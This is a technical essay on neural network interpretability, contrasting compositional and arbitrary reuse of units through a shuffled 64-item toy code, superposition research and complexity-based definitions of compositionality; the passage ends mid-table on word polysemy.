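Recommender systems, which predict which product, video or advertisement a person will choose next, provide a practical comparison. Many look up a learned embedding for each item. When there are more items than rows in the embedding table, the system can use random hashing, which makes unrelated items share a row. *Enhancing Embedding Representation Stability in Recommendation Systems with Semantic ID* (2025) describes a test on a simplified version of Meta's advertisement ranking model, in which three items share a row on average. The alternative is a semantic ID, a short sequence of codes computed from an item's images and text, so that similar items share codes. According to *IDs That Mean Something* (2026), Google, Kuaishou and Meta have deployed semantic IDs in ranking systems and found that they help with "cold" items, which have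 little or no history.

The test closest to the shuffle of the 64 items is in *Beyond ICD Codes* (2026), where a small language model reads hospital records and assigns diagnoses from an international classification. Each diagnosis has a semantic ID. For comparison, one version randomly reassigns the same IDs among the diagnoses, and another gives each diagnosis a unique token so that diagnoses share no tokens.

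| Codes for the diagnoses | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic IDs | 56.35 | 8.10 |
| The same IDs, reassigned at random | 53.74 | 6.44 |
| A unique token for each diagnosis | 54.00 | 6.92 |

Both scores combine the fraction of assigned diagnoses that are correct with the fraction of correct diagnoses that the model finds. Micro-F1 pools all diagnoses, while macro-F1 gives each diagnosis equal weight, however rare. Random reassignment lowered micro-F1 by about 5% and macro-F1 by about 20%, which suggests that rare diagnoses benefit most from related neighbours. Randomly shared codes did no better than unshared ones, so the gain came from what the codes had in common rather than from sharing itself. However, people chose these codes for a model's output, and a hidden layer might adapt to a poor assignment as it trains.

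*Preserving Item Semantics for Free* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that training always makes up for a poor start. It studies a recommender built on a language model, which needs a new embedding for every code. With the items' semantic IDs unchanged, the paper compares three starting points for each embedding: the average content of the items with that code, random values, and the average for a different code. For cold items in a data set of beauty products, the scores were 0.023 with the correct averages, 0.016 with random values and 0.012 with mismatched averages, so mismatched content was worse than none. After training, the mismatched embeddings had a similarity of at least 0.94 to their starting values and had not moved towards the correct averages.

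Popular items can do better with unique IDs than with shared codes. Liu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *The Best of the Two Worlds*, compare semantic IDs, which are built from shared codes, with a unique ID for every item. Shared codes help the many items that people rarely choose, but blur the differences between popular items, for which the system has enough data to learn each one separately. Liu et al. call this a seesaw between popular and rare items, and combine both kinds of ID to avoid it.

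### What a fixed k costs

In a compositional code with one unit per component, each component of an item uses one of the k active units. Suppose the 64 coloured objects also come in eight sizes, which makes 512 items with three components each. With k = 3, 24 units are enough, eight for each property. With k = 2, some units have to stand for two components. The smallest such arrangement has 72 units, 64 for the combinations of colour and object and eight for the sizes. With k = 1, each of the 512 items needs its own unit.

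An arbitrary code needs fewer units as long as k is larger than one:

| k | Units with components or merged components | Units with arbitrary code words |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 16 |
| 2 | 72 | 33 |
| 1 | 512 | 512 |

In this example, arbitrary reuse saves a third of the units at k = 3 and more than half at k = 2, so lowering k makes it more attractive. Greater sparsity therefore does not automatically push a layer towards units with simple meanings.

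A layer can also leave components out. With 24 units but k = 2, only two of the three units for a small red car can be active. If the unit for "small" has the lowest sum, the layer represents a red car of unknown size. The unit for "red" may be inactive for another red item whose other properties produce higher sums, so its inactivity doesn't mean that red is absent. A layer with k = 8 has the same problem whenever an input has more than eight components that matter to the task.

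### Why the loss can favour mixed units

At k = 1, a layer with fewer units than items must assign several items to one unit, and those items can't be distinguished afterwards. Bricken and colleagues' example of four features and one on-off unit is a small case of this, and the same argument applies to larger layers. Suppose the 64 coloured objects are equally common, each calls for a different next word, and the layer has 16 units with one active. If 15 units each respond to a single item, the last unit must respond to the other 49, and the model's average cross-entropy loss is (49/64) ln 49, or about 2.98. If every unit responds to four items, the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39.

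Cross-entropy here measures the uncertainty left in the model's prediction of the next word. The layer removes the most uncertainty when all of its units are active equally often, and a unit reserved for one rare item is active too seldom to contribute much. A unit with a single meaning can still be best if the feature it responds to is common. In the four-feature example, if A makes up half of the inputs, a unit that responds only to A is active half of the time.

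The loss is ln 4 for every way of dividing the 64 items into sixteen groups of four, whether a unit serves four red things or four unrelated things. The grouping matters when related items require the same answer. If the next word depends only on colour, eight units, one per colour, bring the loss to zero, while random groups of four usually leave some uncertainty. Cross-entropy can therefore lead a layer to share units, but whether the sharing follows components depends on the task.

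The result also depends on the loss. If training minimises the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, the loss in the 16-unit example is 0.75 for both arrangements. Bricken and colleagues note that models trained with squared error may do equally well with either kind of unit and sometimes do better with single-meaning units. So their objection to sparse architectures applies to language models, which train with cross-entropy, but not to their sparse autoencoders, which train with squared error.

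Their argument is strongest at k = 1, where there are only as many code words as units. At k = 8 every item can have its own code word, so a layer no longer has to merge items for lack of code words. It could still assign them arbitrarily.

### Specialized units without a top-k rule

Units can also specialise in one group of inputs without competing for k places. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 units to predict a number, using squared error. Each input was a list of 60 numbers drawn from one of 25 clusters. The first 25 numbers indicated the cluster, and the last 10 were irrelevant. In each cluster, a different one of the middle 25 numbers alone determined the answer. The networks received no cluster labels, so they had to learn both how to recognise each cluster and which number mattered there.

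Abedsoltan and colleagues measured two properties. The specialization score of a unit shows how closely its weights align with the directions that matter for a single cluster. With w for the unit's weights, μ for the direction of the cluster's centre and v for the direction that determines the answer, it is

S = √(⟨w, μ⟩² + ⟨w, v⟩²) / ‖w‖,

taken for the cluster that gives the highest value. A unit counts as specialized if S is at least 0.9. "Monosemantic" means having a single meaning, and the monosemanticity score is the share of the unit's squared activation that comes from its own cluster. It would be 1/25, or 0.04, if the unit responded equally to all clusters.

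The networks differed only in their activation functions. GELU is a smooth version of ReLU. In the gated functions ReGLU and SwiGLU, each unit computes two weighted sums, transforms one to act as a gate, and multiplies the other by it.

| Activation function | Active units | Specialized, as share of active units | Mean monosemanticity score of specialized units | Specialized units with a score above ½ |
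|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7% | 0.654 | 65.7% |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7% | 0.442 | 45.7% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3% | 0.945 | 95.6% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7% | 0.665 | 71.8% |

The "active" units in this table are the ones that together account for 99.9% of the total importance in the trained network, not the ones that respond to a single input. When the researchers randomized the weights' directions, almost no units counted as specialized, so the alignment was not due to chance.

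The two scores can diverge because the number that matters in one cluster also varies in all the others, so a unit with the right weights will respond in those clusters too unless something suppresses it. ReGLU sets a unit to zero whenever its gate is negative, which may be why its specialized units respond almost exclusively to their own clusters. GELU produced the largest share of specialized units but the lowest monosemanticity scores. Multiplying the two shares gives the proportion of active units that were both specialized and mostly active for their own cluster, which was about 10% for ReLU, 36% for GELU, 42% for ReGLU and 41% for SwiGLU. Even in the gated networks, more than half of the active units did not meet both criteria.

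The figures also depend on the data. In another experiment with 50 clusters whose directions could overlap, 22% of the active ReLU units were specialized, and 99.5% of those drew most of their squared activation from their own cluster.

These networks had far more units than clusters, so they had little need to share units arbitrarily. The clusters also had no components that could recombine, so the results don't show whether the same training would produce separate units for "red" and "car". But specialization had a measurable benefit. With one or two clusters, a method that learns a single set of important directions for all inputs did about as well as the networks. As the number of clusters grew, that method lost most of its advantage over one that learns no directions, while the networks outperformed both.

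## Why arbitrary reuse defeats the reading of single units

Reading a unit requires a short description of when it is active. The description must hold whichever other units are active, and it must predict one kind of effect from changing the unit. A unit that a layer reuses compositionally can meet all three conditions, because the name of its component serves as the description, but it doesn't always do so. A unit that a layer reuses arbitrarily fails all three, to different degrees. The 64 coloured objects make it possible to measure these differences.

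### How long the description is

In the compositional code, describing a unit means picking one of 16 components, such as "red" or "car", which takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. In the shuffled code, unit 4 is active for the red car, the blue house and six other items, and the only full description is a list of all eight. There are C(64, 8), or about 4.4 billion, possible sets of eight items, so specifying one takes about 32 bits.

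The longer description doesn't mean that the unit gives more information about the input. If all items are equally common, seeing any unit active cuts the candidates from 64 to 8, which is worth log₂(64/8) = 3 bits in either code. When compositional unit 1 is active, all 3 bits are about the colour, and an observer learns nothing about the object. When a shuffled unit is active, the eight remaining items have between five and six different colours on average, so an observer learns little about the colour.

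To calculate how much, write c for the number of the unit's eight items that have a given colour. The information about colour is then

⅛ Σ c log₂ c,

where the sum runs over the eight colours and a colour with c = 0 adds nothing. If all eight items are red, this gives 3 bits. If each has a different colour, it gives zero. The average over all possible shuffles is about 0.7 bits, which the unit provides purely by chance. The same holds for the object. The other 1.6 bits concern only how colours and objects go together, for example that a red thing in this set must be a car.

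| | Compositional unit for "red" | Shuffled unit, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Bits needed to describe the unit | 4 | 32 |
| Bits about the item when the unit is active | 3 | 3 |
| of which about colour alone | 3 | 0.7 |
| of which about the object alone | 0 | 0.7 |
| of which about their combination only | 0 | 1.6 |

The 4-bit description works only if the reader already knows the sixteen components. Inventing a word for the eight items of unit 4 would make their description short too, but explaining the word to anyone else would take the 32-bit list.

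A shuffled layer can also look more readable than it is. The chance that at least four of a unit's eight items share a particular colour or object is about 0.6%, but with 16 components and 16 units there are 256 combinations, and on average 1.6 of them will meet this threshold. Even though the code words were assigned at random, a person who searches the whole layer for labels will therefore often find a unit that seems to be "mostly about boats".

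### Whether the description holds in any company

In the compositional layer, unit 1 means "red" whether it is active with unit 9 (car) or unit 10 (house). In the shuffled layer, unit 4 helps represent a red car when unit 14 is also active and a blue house when unit 11 is, so the label "red" would be correct only for the car.

The list of eight items is correct in both cases, but under arbitrary reuse, no short description of the unit holds independently of the other units. The reader has to choose between a long list that always holds and a brief label that holds only in combination with certain other units.

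Neuroscientists have a measure for how much a pattern of activity conveys beyond its parts. Schneidman, Puchalla and colleagues, in *Synergy from Silence in a Combinatorial Neural Code*, recorded cells in the retinas of salamanders and guinea pigs while showing them the same short films over and over. The information that a pattern σ conveys about the film S is

I(σ; S) = (1/T) ∫ (r(t)/r̄) log₂(r(t)/r̄) dt,

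where the integral covers the film's length T, r(t) is how often the pattern occurs at moment t and r̄ is its average rate. A pattern that occurs only at a few particular moments conveys a lot. For two cells A and B, the synergy is

ΔI = I(A and B) − I(A) − I(B).

A positive value means that part of the information is available only to someone who looks at both cells.

The same subtraction works for the 64 items, with colours in place of moments in the film. In the compositional code, the "red" unit gives 3 bits about colour, the "car" unit gives none, and the two together give 3, so the synergy is zero. In the shuffled code, each of the two units gives about 0.7 bits on average and the pair gives 3, so the synergy is about 1.6 bits. Reading the units separately therefore misses more than half of the layer's information about an item's colour. Shuffling does not create synergy about which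 of the 64 items is present, because in both codes each unit gives 3 bits about that and the pair gives 6.

Schneidman and colleagues found that when one retinal cell fired and another stayed silent, the pair often conveyed more information than the sum of their separate contributions, even though silence alone conveyed almost nothing (0.011 bits for 20 milliseconds). With one cell firing and three silent, this synergy averaged 0.5 bits in salamanders and about half that in guinea pigs. The second cell's silence rules out some of the scenes that make the first cell fire, so the remaining scenes can look quite different on average. The synergy occurred among cells with similar but not identical functions, and hardly at all among cells with identical or unrelated functions. When two nearby salamander cells fired together, by contrast, they conveyed about 1.1 bits less than the sum of their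 separate contributions.

Each of these cells responds to a definite pattern of light, so their code words were not assigned at random. A simple model of overlapping responses with a threshold reproduced the effect. A unit's meaning can therefore depend on other units without arbitrary reuse. The dependence was moderate, though, because a single spike in the salamander conveyed 3.6 bits by itself.

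Ordinary words also depend on context. Red wine is closer to purple and red hair is closer to orange, so a unit that is active for both is "red" only in a loose sense. Compositional units are therefore more independent of context than shuffled ones, but not completely independent. The shift in "red" is small, because the shades are close to each other, and predictable to anyone who has seen red hair. In the shuffled code, nobody could predict without the codebook that replacing unit 14 with unit 11 turns a red car into a blue house.

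Unlike arbitrary reuse, the binding problem leaves single units readable. When a layer represents two objects at once, it doesn't show which of them is red, but the label on unit 1 is still correct because something red is there. The layer doesn't show how the units relate, which limits the reading of the whole pattern.

However, solving this problem may make a network's units harder to read. Wattenberg and Viégas discuss networks that track which properties belong together by attaching an identifier to each object. The identifier refers to an object without describing it, so it may have no interpretation in terms of the input. A unit that was part of such an identifier would be hard to label even if every other unit in the layer had clear components.

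### Whether changing the unit has one kind of effect

Suppose a later layer identifies the item from its two active units, and a researcher replaces unit 1 with unit 5 whenever unit 1 is active. In the compositional code, {1, 9} becomes {5, 9}, so the later layer identifies the red car as a blue car. It also identifies the other seven red things as blue, and it still identifies the kind of object correctly in all eight cases.

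In the shuffled code, the researcher could replace unit 4 with unit 1 in the same way. Each of the eight affected items then gets the code word of another item, which could be any of the rest. On average, fewer than one of the eight (8 × 7/63, or about 0.9) will still be the same kind of object. Turning unit 4 off leaves the red car with only unit 14, which fits eight unrelated items, and the blue house with only unit 11, which fits eight others. In the compositional code, turning off the "red" unit would still leave the red car identifiable as a car.

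Every unit in both codes serves eight items, so a researcher cannot change the red car alone by altering one unit. A researcher who turns off the "red" unit can list the affected items from its label. But turning off shuffled unit 4 to change the red car will also disturb a blue house and six other items unrelated to that aim.

A good label for when a unit is active still doesn't guarantee a good prediction of its effect. A unit's incoming weights determine when it is active, and its outgoing weights determine what happens next. Wattenberg and Viégas give a hypothetical example with toxic language. A layer adds information about the previous word to each word's representation:

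t′ᵢ = tᵢ + A tᵢ₋₁,

where tᵢ is the vector for word i and A is a matrix that moves the old information into a different direction. If v is the direction for toxicity, the layer now contains it twice, as v for the current word and as Av for the previous one. A researcher who fits a toxicity detector on harmless final words will find Av. But the next word may depend much more on the toxicity of the current word, so subtracting Av could do little. The best direction for predicting toxic output and the best direction for preventing it would differ.

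Several groups have reported such mismatches in language models. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest the duplicated features as one possible cause but have not shown that they are the actual cause. In the example, toxicity is a good component, and the label on Av ("the previous word was toxic") is short and correct, but the label isn't enough to predict what an intervention will do. Compositional reuse makes a single, predictable effect possible, but whether a unit has one also depends on how later layers use it.

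### Codes that a rotation can repair

A unit can serve many inputs through compositional reuse or arbitrary assignment, and of these two, only arbitrary assignment makes single units unreadable. Rotating the compositional code also makes them unreadable.

The damage from a rotation is easier to undo because each component still has its own direction. Sixteen directions with 4-bit labels describe the rotated layer just as well as sixteen units described the original.

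In the shuffled code, "red" usually has no direction, for the same reason that a later unit cannot pick out red cars and blue houses in the compositional code. The red car has the code word {4, 14} and the red house has {7, 9}. The items with the code words {4, 9} and {7, 14} use the same four units, so if neither of them is red, no weighted sum can separate them from the red car and the red house. For "red" to have a direction, at least one of them must be red, which has only about a one in five chance when code words are assigned at random, and the same condition must hold for every other pair of red items that share no unit.

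Individual items do have directions. The sum of the activations of units 4 and 14 is 2 for the red car, 1 for the fourteen items that share one unit with it, and 0 for the rest. The main reply to the argument relies on these directions.

### Reading the code word instead of the unit

An arbitrary code can still be read if whole code words are read instead of single units. Someone with the codebook can look up {4, 14} and find "red car". That label is short, it is correct whatever the individual units do elsewhere, and replacing the whole code word with another has a single, predictable effect. The code word therefore meets the conditions that the single unit failed, at least as long as the layer represents only one item at a time.

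The reply is correct, but the shuffled code needs 64 labels where the compositional code needs 16. With a third property, such as eight sizes, the numbers would be 512 and 24. Olah considers this the main reason to care about composition, because the number of parts a person has to understand grows only linearly while the number of combinations grows exponentially. The shuffled code needs extra labels only because the items have components that it does not use. If the 64 items were unrelated, every code would need 64 labels.

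Finding the code words is a separate problem. A person could check all 120 pairs of 16 units, but not every possible set of 8 active units in a layer of 8,192. Earlier work had found that the strong activations of a polysemantic unit fall into coherent clusters, each with its own concept. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* proposes that a few other units, active at the same time, identify each cluster. If so, a common feature would be a small group of units, and a person could start from one unit and find the rest. The paper also considers it likely that some features spread over many units, and says that such diffuse activity is much harder to interpret. To inspect features by hand, a researcher therefore has to assume that the groups are small.

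### Feature channel coding

Adler and colleagues proposed feature channel coding, a detailed theory of what such groups might look like in networks that compute logical formulas. A year earlier, *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) had developed the idea for the AND operation and proved the first lower bounds on how large a network must be to compute in superposition.

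In the earlier example, units 4 and 10 each compute the AND of inputs 3 and 6. These two units are the code of that AND, and a later layer averages their results. Giving every pair of inputs its own unit would be simpler, but would take too many units when there are many pairs.

Other ANDs have their own codes, and the codes overlap. Suppose the same layer also computes the AND of inputs 2 and 5, using units 4 and 7. Unit 4 then computes ReLU(x₂ + x₃ + x₅ + x₆ − 1). The activations for some inputs are as follows.

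| Inputs that are on | Unit 4 | Unit 7 | Unit 10 | Average for "3 and 6" | Average for "2 and 5" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| 2 and 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| 3 and 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| 2, 3 and 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1½ | 1 |

Unit 4 is active in every row. Its activity alone shows only that at least two of its four inputs are on, which can happen when neither AND is true, as in the third row. Units 4 and 10 together give the right answer for "3 and 6" in all four rows, if the later layer counts values of 1 or more as true and ½ as false.

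In the last row, the average for "2 and 5" wrongly reaches 1 even though input 5 is off, because the extra input raises unit 4 to 2. Such errors become rarer when each code has more units, when two codes share fewer of them, and when few inputs are on at a time. The reuse of unit 4 is arbitrary because, as long as inputs are sparse and codes overlap little, it doesn't matter which units belong to which AND.

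Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, analysed a version in which chance does all the assigning. Their layer has to compute the AND of every pair among m inputs. Each of its d units receives each input with probability

p = (log² m)/√d,

and subtracts 1, as above. Two given inputs then have p²d = log⁴ m units in common on average, and the network reads their AND by averaging over those units. Three given inputs have only p³d units in common. So a third input that happens to be on interferes with just a fraction p of the units that matter, and the averaging dilutes its effect. The number of units needed for a given accuracy grows far more slowly than the number of pairs.

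These results hold for very large m, and there may be no savings in small networks. If we take the formula literally and use natural logarithms, keeping p at a tenth requires about 45,000 units for 100 inputs, whereas one unit per pair would take only 4,950. For 10,000 inputs, it requires about 720,000 units, compared with about 50 million at one unit per pair.

Hänni and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide layer represents all of these ANDs with its random initial weights, before any training. To read one of them, a later layer adds the activations of the units that both inputs push in the same direction and subtracts those of the others.

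### Finding the codes in trained networks

To find the codes in a trained network, Adler and colleagues sorted the weights by sign and looked for units at which the inputs of one AND show the same pattern. The set of these units is the code of that AND. In a trained network with 16 units, they found that unit 4 served four different ANDs. They also used the procedure in reverse, recovering the learned formula from the weights alone. According to *Toy Models of Combinatorial Interpretability*, a later version of the same work, the method gives complete interpretations of several small networks without using any activations.

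Sign patterns can also match by accident. If every weight were positive or negative with equal probability, any two inputs would both have positive weights to a quarter of the units on average, or 4 of 16. Adler and colleagues therefore compared the trained weights with random ones, and found the patterns that the theory predicts more often in the trained weights. The codes of different ANDs also overlapped little, as the theory requires.

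Reading codes from signs is harder if the inputs themselves arrive as mixtures. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) describes what such a network learns as

W₁ = C₁C₀⁻¹,

where C₀ is the matrix that mixed the inputs, W₁ contains the layer's weights and C₁ contains the codes. The layer first undoes the mixing and then computes with the separate inputs. A researcher can recover C₁ by multiplying W₁ by C₀, but has to know C₀ first. The paper also defines a feature's code as the placement of sign patterns across units, so that a pattern at one unit is only a part of it.

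Adler and colleagues worked mainly with logical formulas, plus a simple one-dimensional vision task. They left open how to extract codes from deeper layers, where the network's own earlier codes replace known inputs.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, found a similar code for a task with continuous numbers. Their network has 100 inputs, of which two are non-zero on average, and 50 hidden units. It must output ReLU(x) for each input x. With the usual squared error, it learned half of the inputs perfectly and ignored the others. When they trained it instead on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well.

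The trained weights fell into two clearly separate groups, one around 0.34 and one just below zero. The large weights mark each input's code word, which has five to seven units, and each unit belongs to ten to twelve code words. Listing the 11 inputs of a typical unit takes log₂ C(100, 11), or about 47 bits, whereas naming a single input takes fewer than 7. The inputs are independent, so no common property could shorten the list.

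Two experiments show that the networks rely on the code words and that the assignment of code words to inputs is arbitrary. In the first, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim placed the activations from one input on the units of another input's code word. They tested every pair of inputs with code words of equal length, and the strongest output was always the second input's. In the second, they built networks from artificial code words instead of the trained ones, with just three adjustable numbers for the weights.

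| Code words | Error relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| The trained ones, with three adjustable numbers | 1.13 |
| Random | 1.90 |
| Random, with overlaps reduced | 1.36 |
| Equal use of all units | 1.67 |
| Equal use of all units, with overlaps reduced | 1.12 |
| None: half of the inputs learned, half ignored | about 28 |

The best artificial code did as well as the trained one under the same restrictions. Performance depended on how little the code words overlapped and how evenly they spread the load across units, and hardly at all on which units went to which input. The trained network's remaining advantage came from finer variations in its weights, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim could only partly explain.

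Another toy network has to be read as a whole for a different reason. In *neural networks learn bloom filters*, a small ReLU network receives several tokens at once and must assign equal probability to each of them and zero to all others. Training gave each token a seemingly random set of units. The hidden layer marks every unit that belongs to at least one input token, and a token gets a high probability if all of its units are marked. A Bloom filter, a data structure for storing sets compactly, works the same way. It never misses a member but sometimes accepts a non-member whose bits other members have switched on, and the network made the same kind of error. A single inactive unit rules out every token whose set includes it, but an active unit shows only that some such token may be present. This explanation is described in the post as incomplete, with no evidence that language models do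 the same.

Not all small networks learn such tidy codes. *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* reports that a network trained on the ANDs of all pairs of inputs, the task Hänni and colleagues analysed, learned a solution that differs from their sparse construction in some key ways. None of these toy networks used a top-k rule.

Researchers who have succeeded in reading an arbitrary code did so by giving up on explaining single units. In the network with 100 inputs, a person can explain what each code word stands for and predict what will happen if it is replaced with another. But the most anyone can say about any one of the 50 units is which code words it belongs to.

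## What counts as a shared component

Compositional reuse requires a component that all of a unit's items share, but any set of items shares some property. For example, exactly three of the 64 coloured objects have the property "red car or blue boat or green hat".

In the shuffled code, unit 1 is active for a blue car, a green boat and six other items. If we call each of these eight items a "dax", unit 1 is active for exactly the daxes, and its reuse counts as compositional. We can coin words for the other fifteen units in the same way. Each item then has one property from units 1 to 8 and one from units 9 to 16, and every combination occurs once, as with colours and objects. Someone who knew only the coined words would see the shuffled code as compositional and the original code as shuffled. Unless something rules out words like "dax", the difference between compositional and arbitrary reuse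 depends only on the vocabulary of the person describing it.

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of a feature that would settle what counts as a shared component. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single units, directions and parts of circuits among the things researchers call features. Elhage and colleagues rejected defining a feature as "any function of the input" because the features they had observed seemed to be basic abstractions for reasoning about the data, and the same ones formed reliably in different models. Three criteria could make this impression more precise: whether a property shortens the description of a code, whether it carries over to new items, and whether a large enough network would dedicate a unit to it.

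### Shorter descriptions

Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, start from the usual definition, in which the meaning of a complex expression depends on its structure and the meanings of its parts. They object that this allows any dependence, including the one that gives "he kicked the bucket" its idiomatic meaning, so they require the dependence to be simple.

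They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs x, and K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that does so when given y. Let Z be a table of a layer's activations, with one row per input. Elmoznino and colleagues assume that the shortest program for Z first describes each row by a "sentence" of discrete symbols and then converts the sentences into activations. Its length is

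K(Z) = K(p_w) + K(W | p_w) + K(f) + K(Z | W, f),

where W contains the sentences, p_w gives the probability of each sentence, f converts sentences into activations, and the last term corrects the errors that f makes. The compositionality of Z is

C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z | W) = K(Z) / (K(f) + K(Z | W, f)).

The score is high if the activations take many bits to describe on their own but few once the sentences are known. If the function f from sentences to activations is arbitrary, it is a lookup table with an entry for every sentence, so it grows exponentially with sentence length. An f that gives each word its own vector and joins the vectors needs only one entry per word.

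A second version of the definition uses a language Wᴸ that the researcher supplies:

Cᴸ(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z | Wᴸ).

This version separates the two codes for the coloured objects. A list of all 64 code words in random order has 64! possible orders, so it takes log₂ 64!, or about 296 bits. If the reader also has the names of the items in the same order, the compositional code requires only knowing which unit stands for which colour or object. There are 2 × 8! × 8! possibilities, which takes about 32 bits. The names don't help with the shuffled code, which still takes 296 bits. The scores are therefore about 9.4 for the compositional code and 1, the lowest possible, for the shuffled one. With eight sizes as a third property, the compositional codebook would take about 48 bits and the shuffled one about 3,875.

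The first version, C(Z), gives both codes the same score. The two layers produce the same 64 patterns equally often, so the same program describes both tables of activations. The codes differ in which item produces which pattern, but C(Z) does not depend on the items. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the related point that it can be possible to decode a feature's values from a layer but impossible to identify the directions that generated the activations. Here, a decoder with a full table could use either code to recover the item's colour and whether it is a dax.

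Using Cᴸ(Z) brings back the original objection, because someone has to choose the language. If the names are the coined words, the shuffled code scores 9.4 and the compositional code scores 1. Compression alone gives no reason to prefer either vocabulary, so we have to look at the form in which the network receives its inputs. A short program can detect red in a photograph from the light in part of the picture, whereas the shortest program for "dax" presumably has to work out the colour and the object and then look them up in the list. But if each of the 64 items arrived as a single arbitrary symbol, the form of the input would give no reason to prefer either vocabulary. Only a further regularity, such as similar words following all the red items, could then make "red" the simpler property.

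### The 2026 definition

Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, criticise definitions that rely on parts supplied from outside. They replace the ratio with a comparison between wholes and parts. For a string x made of two pieces, x_a and x_b, the new compositional structure is

C(x_a, x_b → x) = K(m_x | m_xa, m_xb).

Here m_x is the best model of x, meaning the one that minimises the length of the model plus the length of whatever the model leaves unexplained. If several models tie, m_x is the simplest of them. The score is the number of bits needed to describe the best model of the whole when the best models of the pieces are already known.

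A model here is like a programmer's library of reusable functions. If a block of code occurs once in each of two programs, a shared function is worth defining only when the programs are considered together. The score counts that function, but not structure that one of the pieces already had, or two unrelated libraries placed side by side.

In the codebooks, for example, let one piece be the eight entries for cars and the other the eight entries for houses. In the compositional codebook, a model of the car entries can encode once that unit 9 is always active, but each colour occurs only once, so a table of colours saves nothing. The same is true of the house entries. Together, the two pieces use each colour unit twice, so it is shorter to encode the table once and apply it to both. The table takes log₂ 8!, or about 15 bits, and neither separate model contains it, so the score is about 15 bits.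 Adding the cups contributes almost nothing, because the table is already there. In the shuffled codebook, no table works for both cars and houses, so the score is close to zero.

Nobody had to declare in advance that colours were components, but the word "red" had to appear in both "red car" and "red house". If the entries used arbitrary serial numbers instead of names, there would be no shared components to find, and if they used the coined words, the shuffled codebook would get the high score. The vocabulary is still chosen, through the format of the data.

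The result also depends on how one divides the whole, for example into cars and houses or into two random halves. Elmoznino and colleagues don't settle which division is right, but conjecture that it is the one with the highest total score.

Neither definition can be computed exactly, since no procedure can find the shortest program in every case. In 2024, Elmoznino and colleagues estimated Cᴸ(Z) by training a network to predict one side of a code from the other and adding up its errors as it learned. They applied this to a game in which two networks invent a language for objects with several attributes. Ordinary training produced languages with a score of 1, so the networks had settled on an arbitrary code. The score rose when the researchers repeatedly reset the networks and started them on examples from the previous generation. The estimate is sensible, but a different learner would make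 different errors and could give a different score.

A search using restricted compressors looked for strings of 128 symbols that score highly under the 2026 definition. The high-scoring strings had more deeply nested repetitions than strings selected for total structure, although their grammars had fewer and shorter rules. The score therefore seems to detect the reuse of parts, but this work has not shown that it stays stable across compressors.

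The choice of programming language changes K by a constant. The constant hardly matters for very long data, but for a codebook this small it could exceed the difference between the codes. The figures of 32 and 296 bits come from counting possible assignments in an agreed vocabulary and do not measure true complexity.

### Recombination in new items

On this criterion, a component is a property that applies to new items without a new decision for each. Red qualifies because a kettle can be red even if no one has seen a red kettle before. Being a dax does not qualify, because the list that defines it contains only the original 64 items and so doesn't determine whether a new kettle is a dax.

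This criterion excludes bare lists. It usually gives the same result as a test based on compression, because a simple rule that fits the known items extends to new ones, whereas a lookup table covers only the items it lists. Elmoznino and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why compositional representations generalise.

The two criteria disagree about "red or a boat". It applies to both a red kettle and a silver boat, so it passes the recombination criterion. Yet a unit that responds to red things and to boats is a standard case of polysemanticity, like the unit for cat heads and the fronts of cars. The compression criterion handles it better. Choosing two of the sixteen components takes about 7 bits, compared with 4 for a single component and 32 for an arbitrary list of eight items, so the mixture is less simple than "red" but much simpler than "dax".

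Recombination also can't help identify a property that never varies separately from another. If zebras are the only striped things in a network's data, "striped" and "zebra" describe the same inputs. A unit that responds to them could have either label, and only new data, such as a striped shirt, would distinguish the two.

### A unit of its own in a large enough network

Elhage and colleagues preferred a definition that counts only properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a unit. This excludes "dax", because two networks with different random starting weights would be unlikely to arrive at the same eight items out of billions of possible lists. It may also exclude "red or a boat", since Elhage and colleagues hope that a larger network would separate the properties that a smaller one mixes.

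*Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) objects that nobody knows when a network is sufficiently large. A unit that mixes two properties might be evidence that the properties belong together, or that the network is still too small. Elhage and colleagues leave open whether superposition would disappear with enough scale.

In a top-k layer, a small k can force units to represent merged components such as "red car" no matter how wide the layer is, so width is the wrong measure of size. The definition applies to such layers only if k grows with the number of units.

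Unlike the other two, this criterion shows that what counts as a component depends on the data and the task, though not on the observer's choice of words. Suppose a shop reduces the prices of eight unrelated products, and a network learns to predict what customers will pay. Every sufficiently large network might then devote a unit to those eight products. The sale gives the products something in common, even though the list looked arbitrary before. Compression gives the same result if the description has to cover the outputs as well as the inputs, since any description of the prices must include the list anyway.

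### One word with two meanings

Some units in language models are active both when "bank" means a lender and when it means the side of a river. This looks like arbitrary reuse. The unit might, however, simply respond to the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested this by comparing the units that are active in pairs of sentences:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
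|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" as a lender in both | "bank" as a lender and as a riverside |
| Different words | a word and its synonym | two unrelated words |

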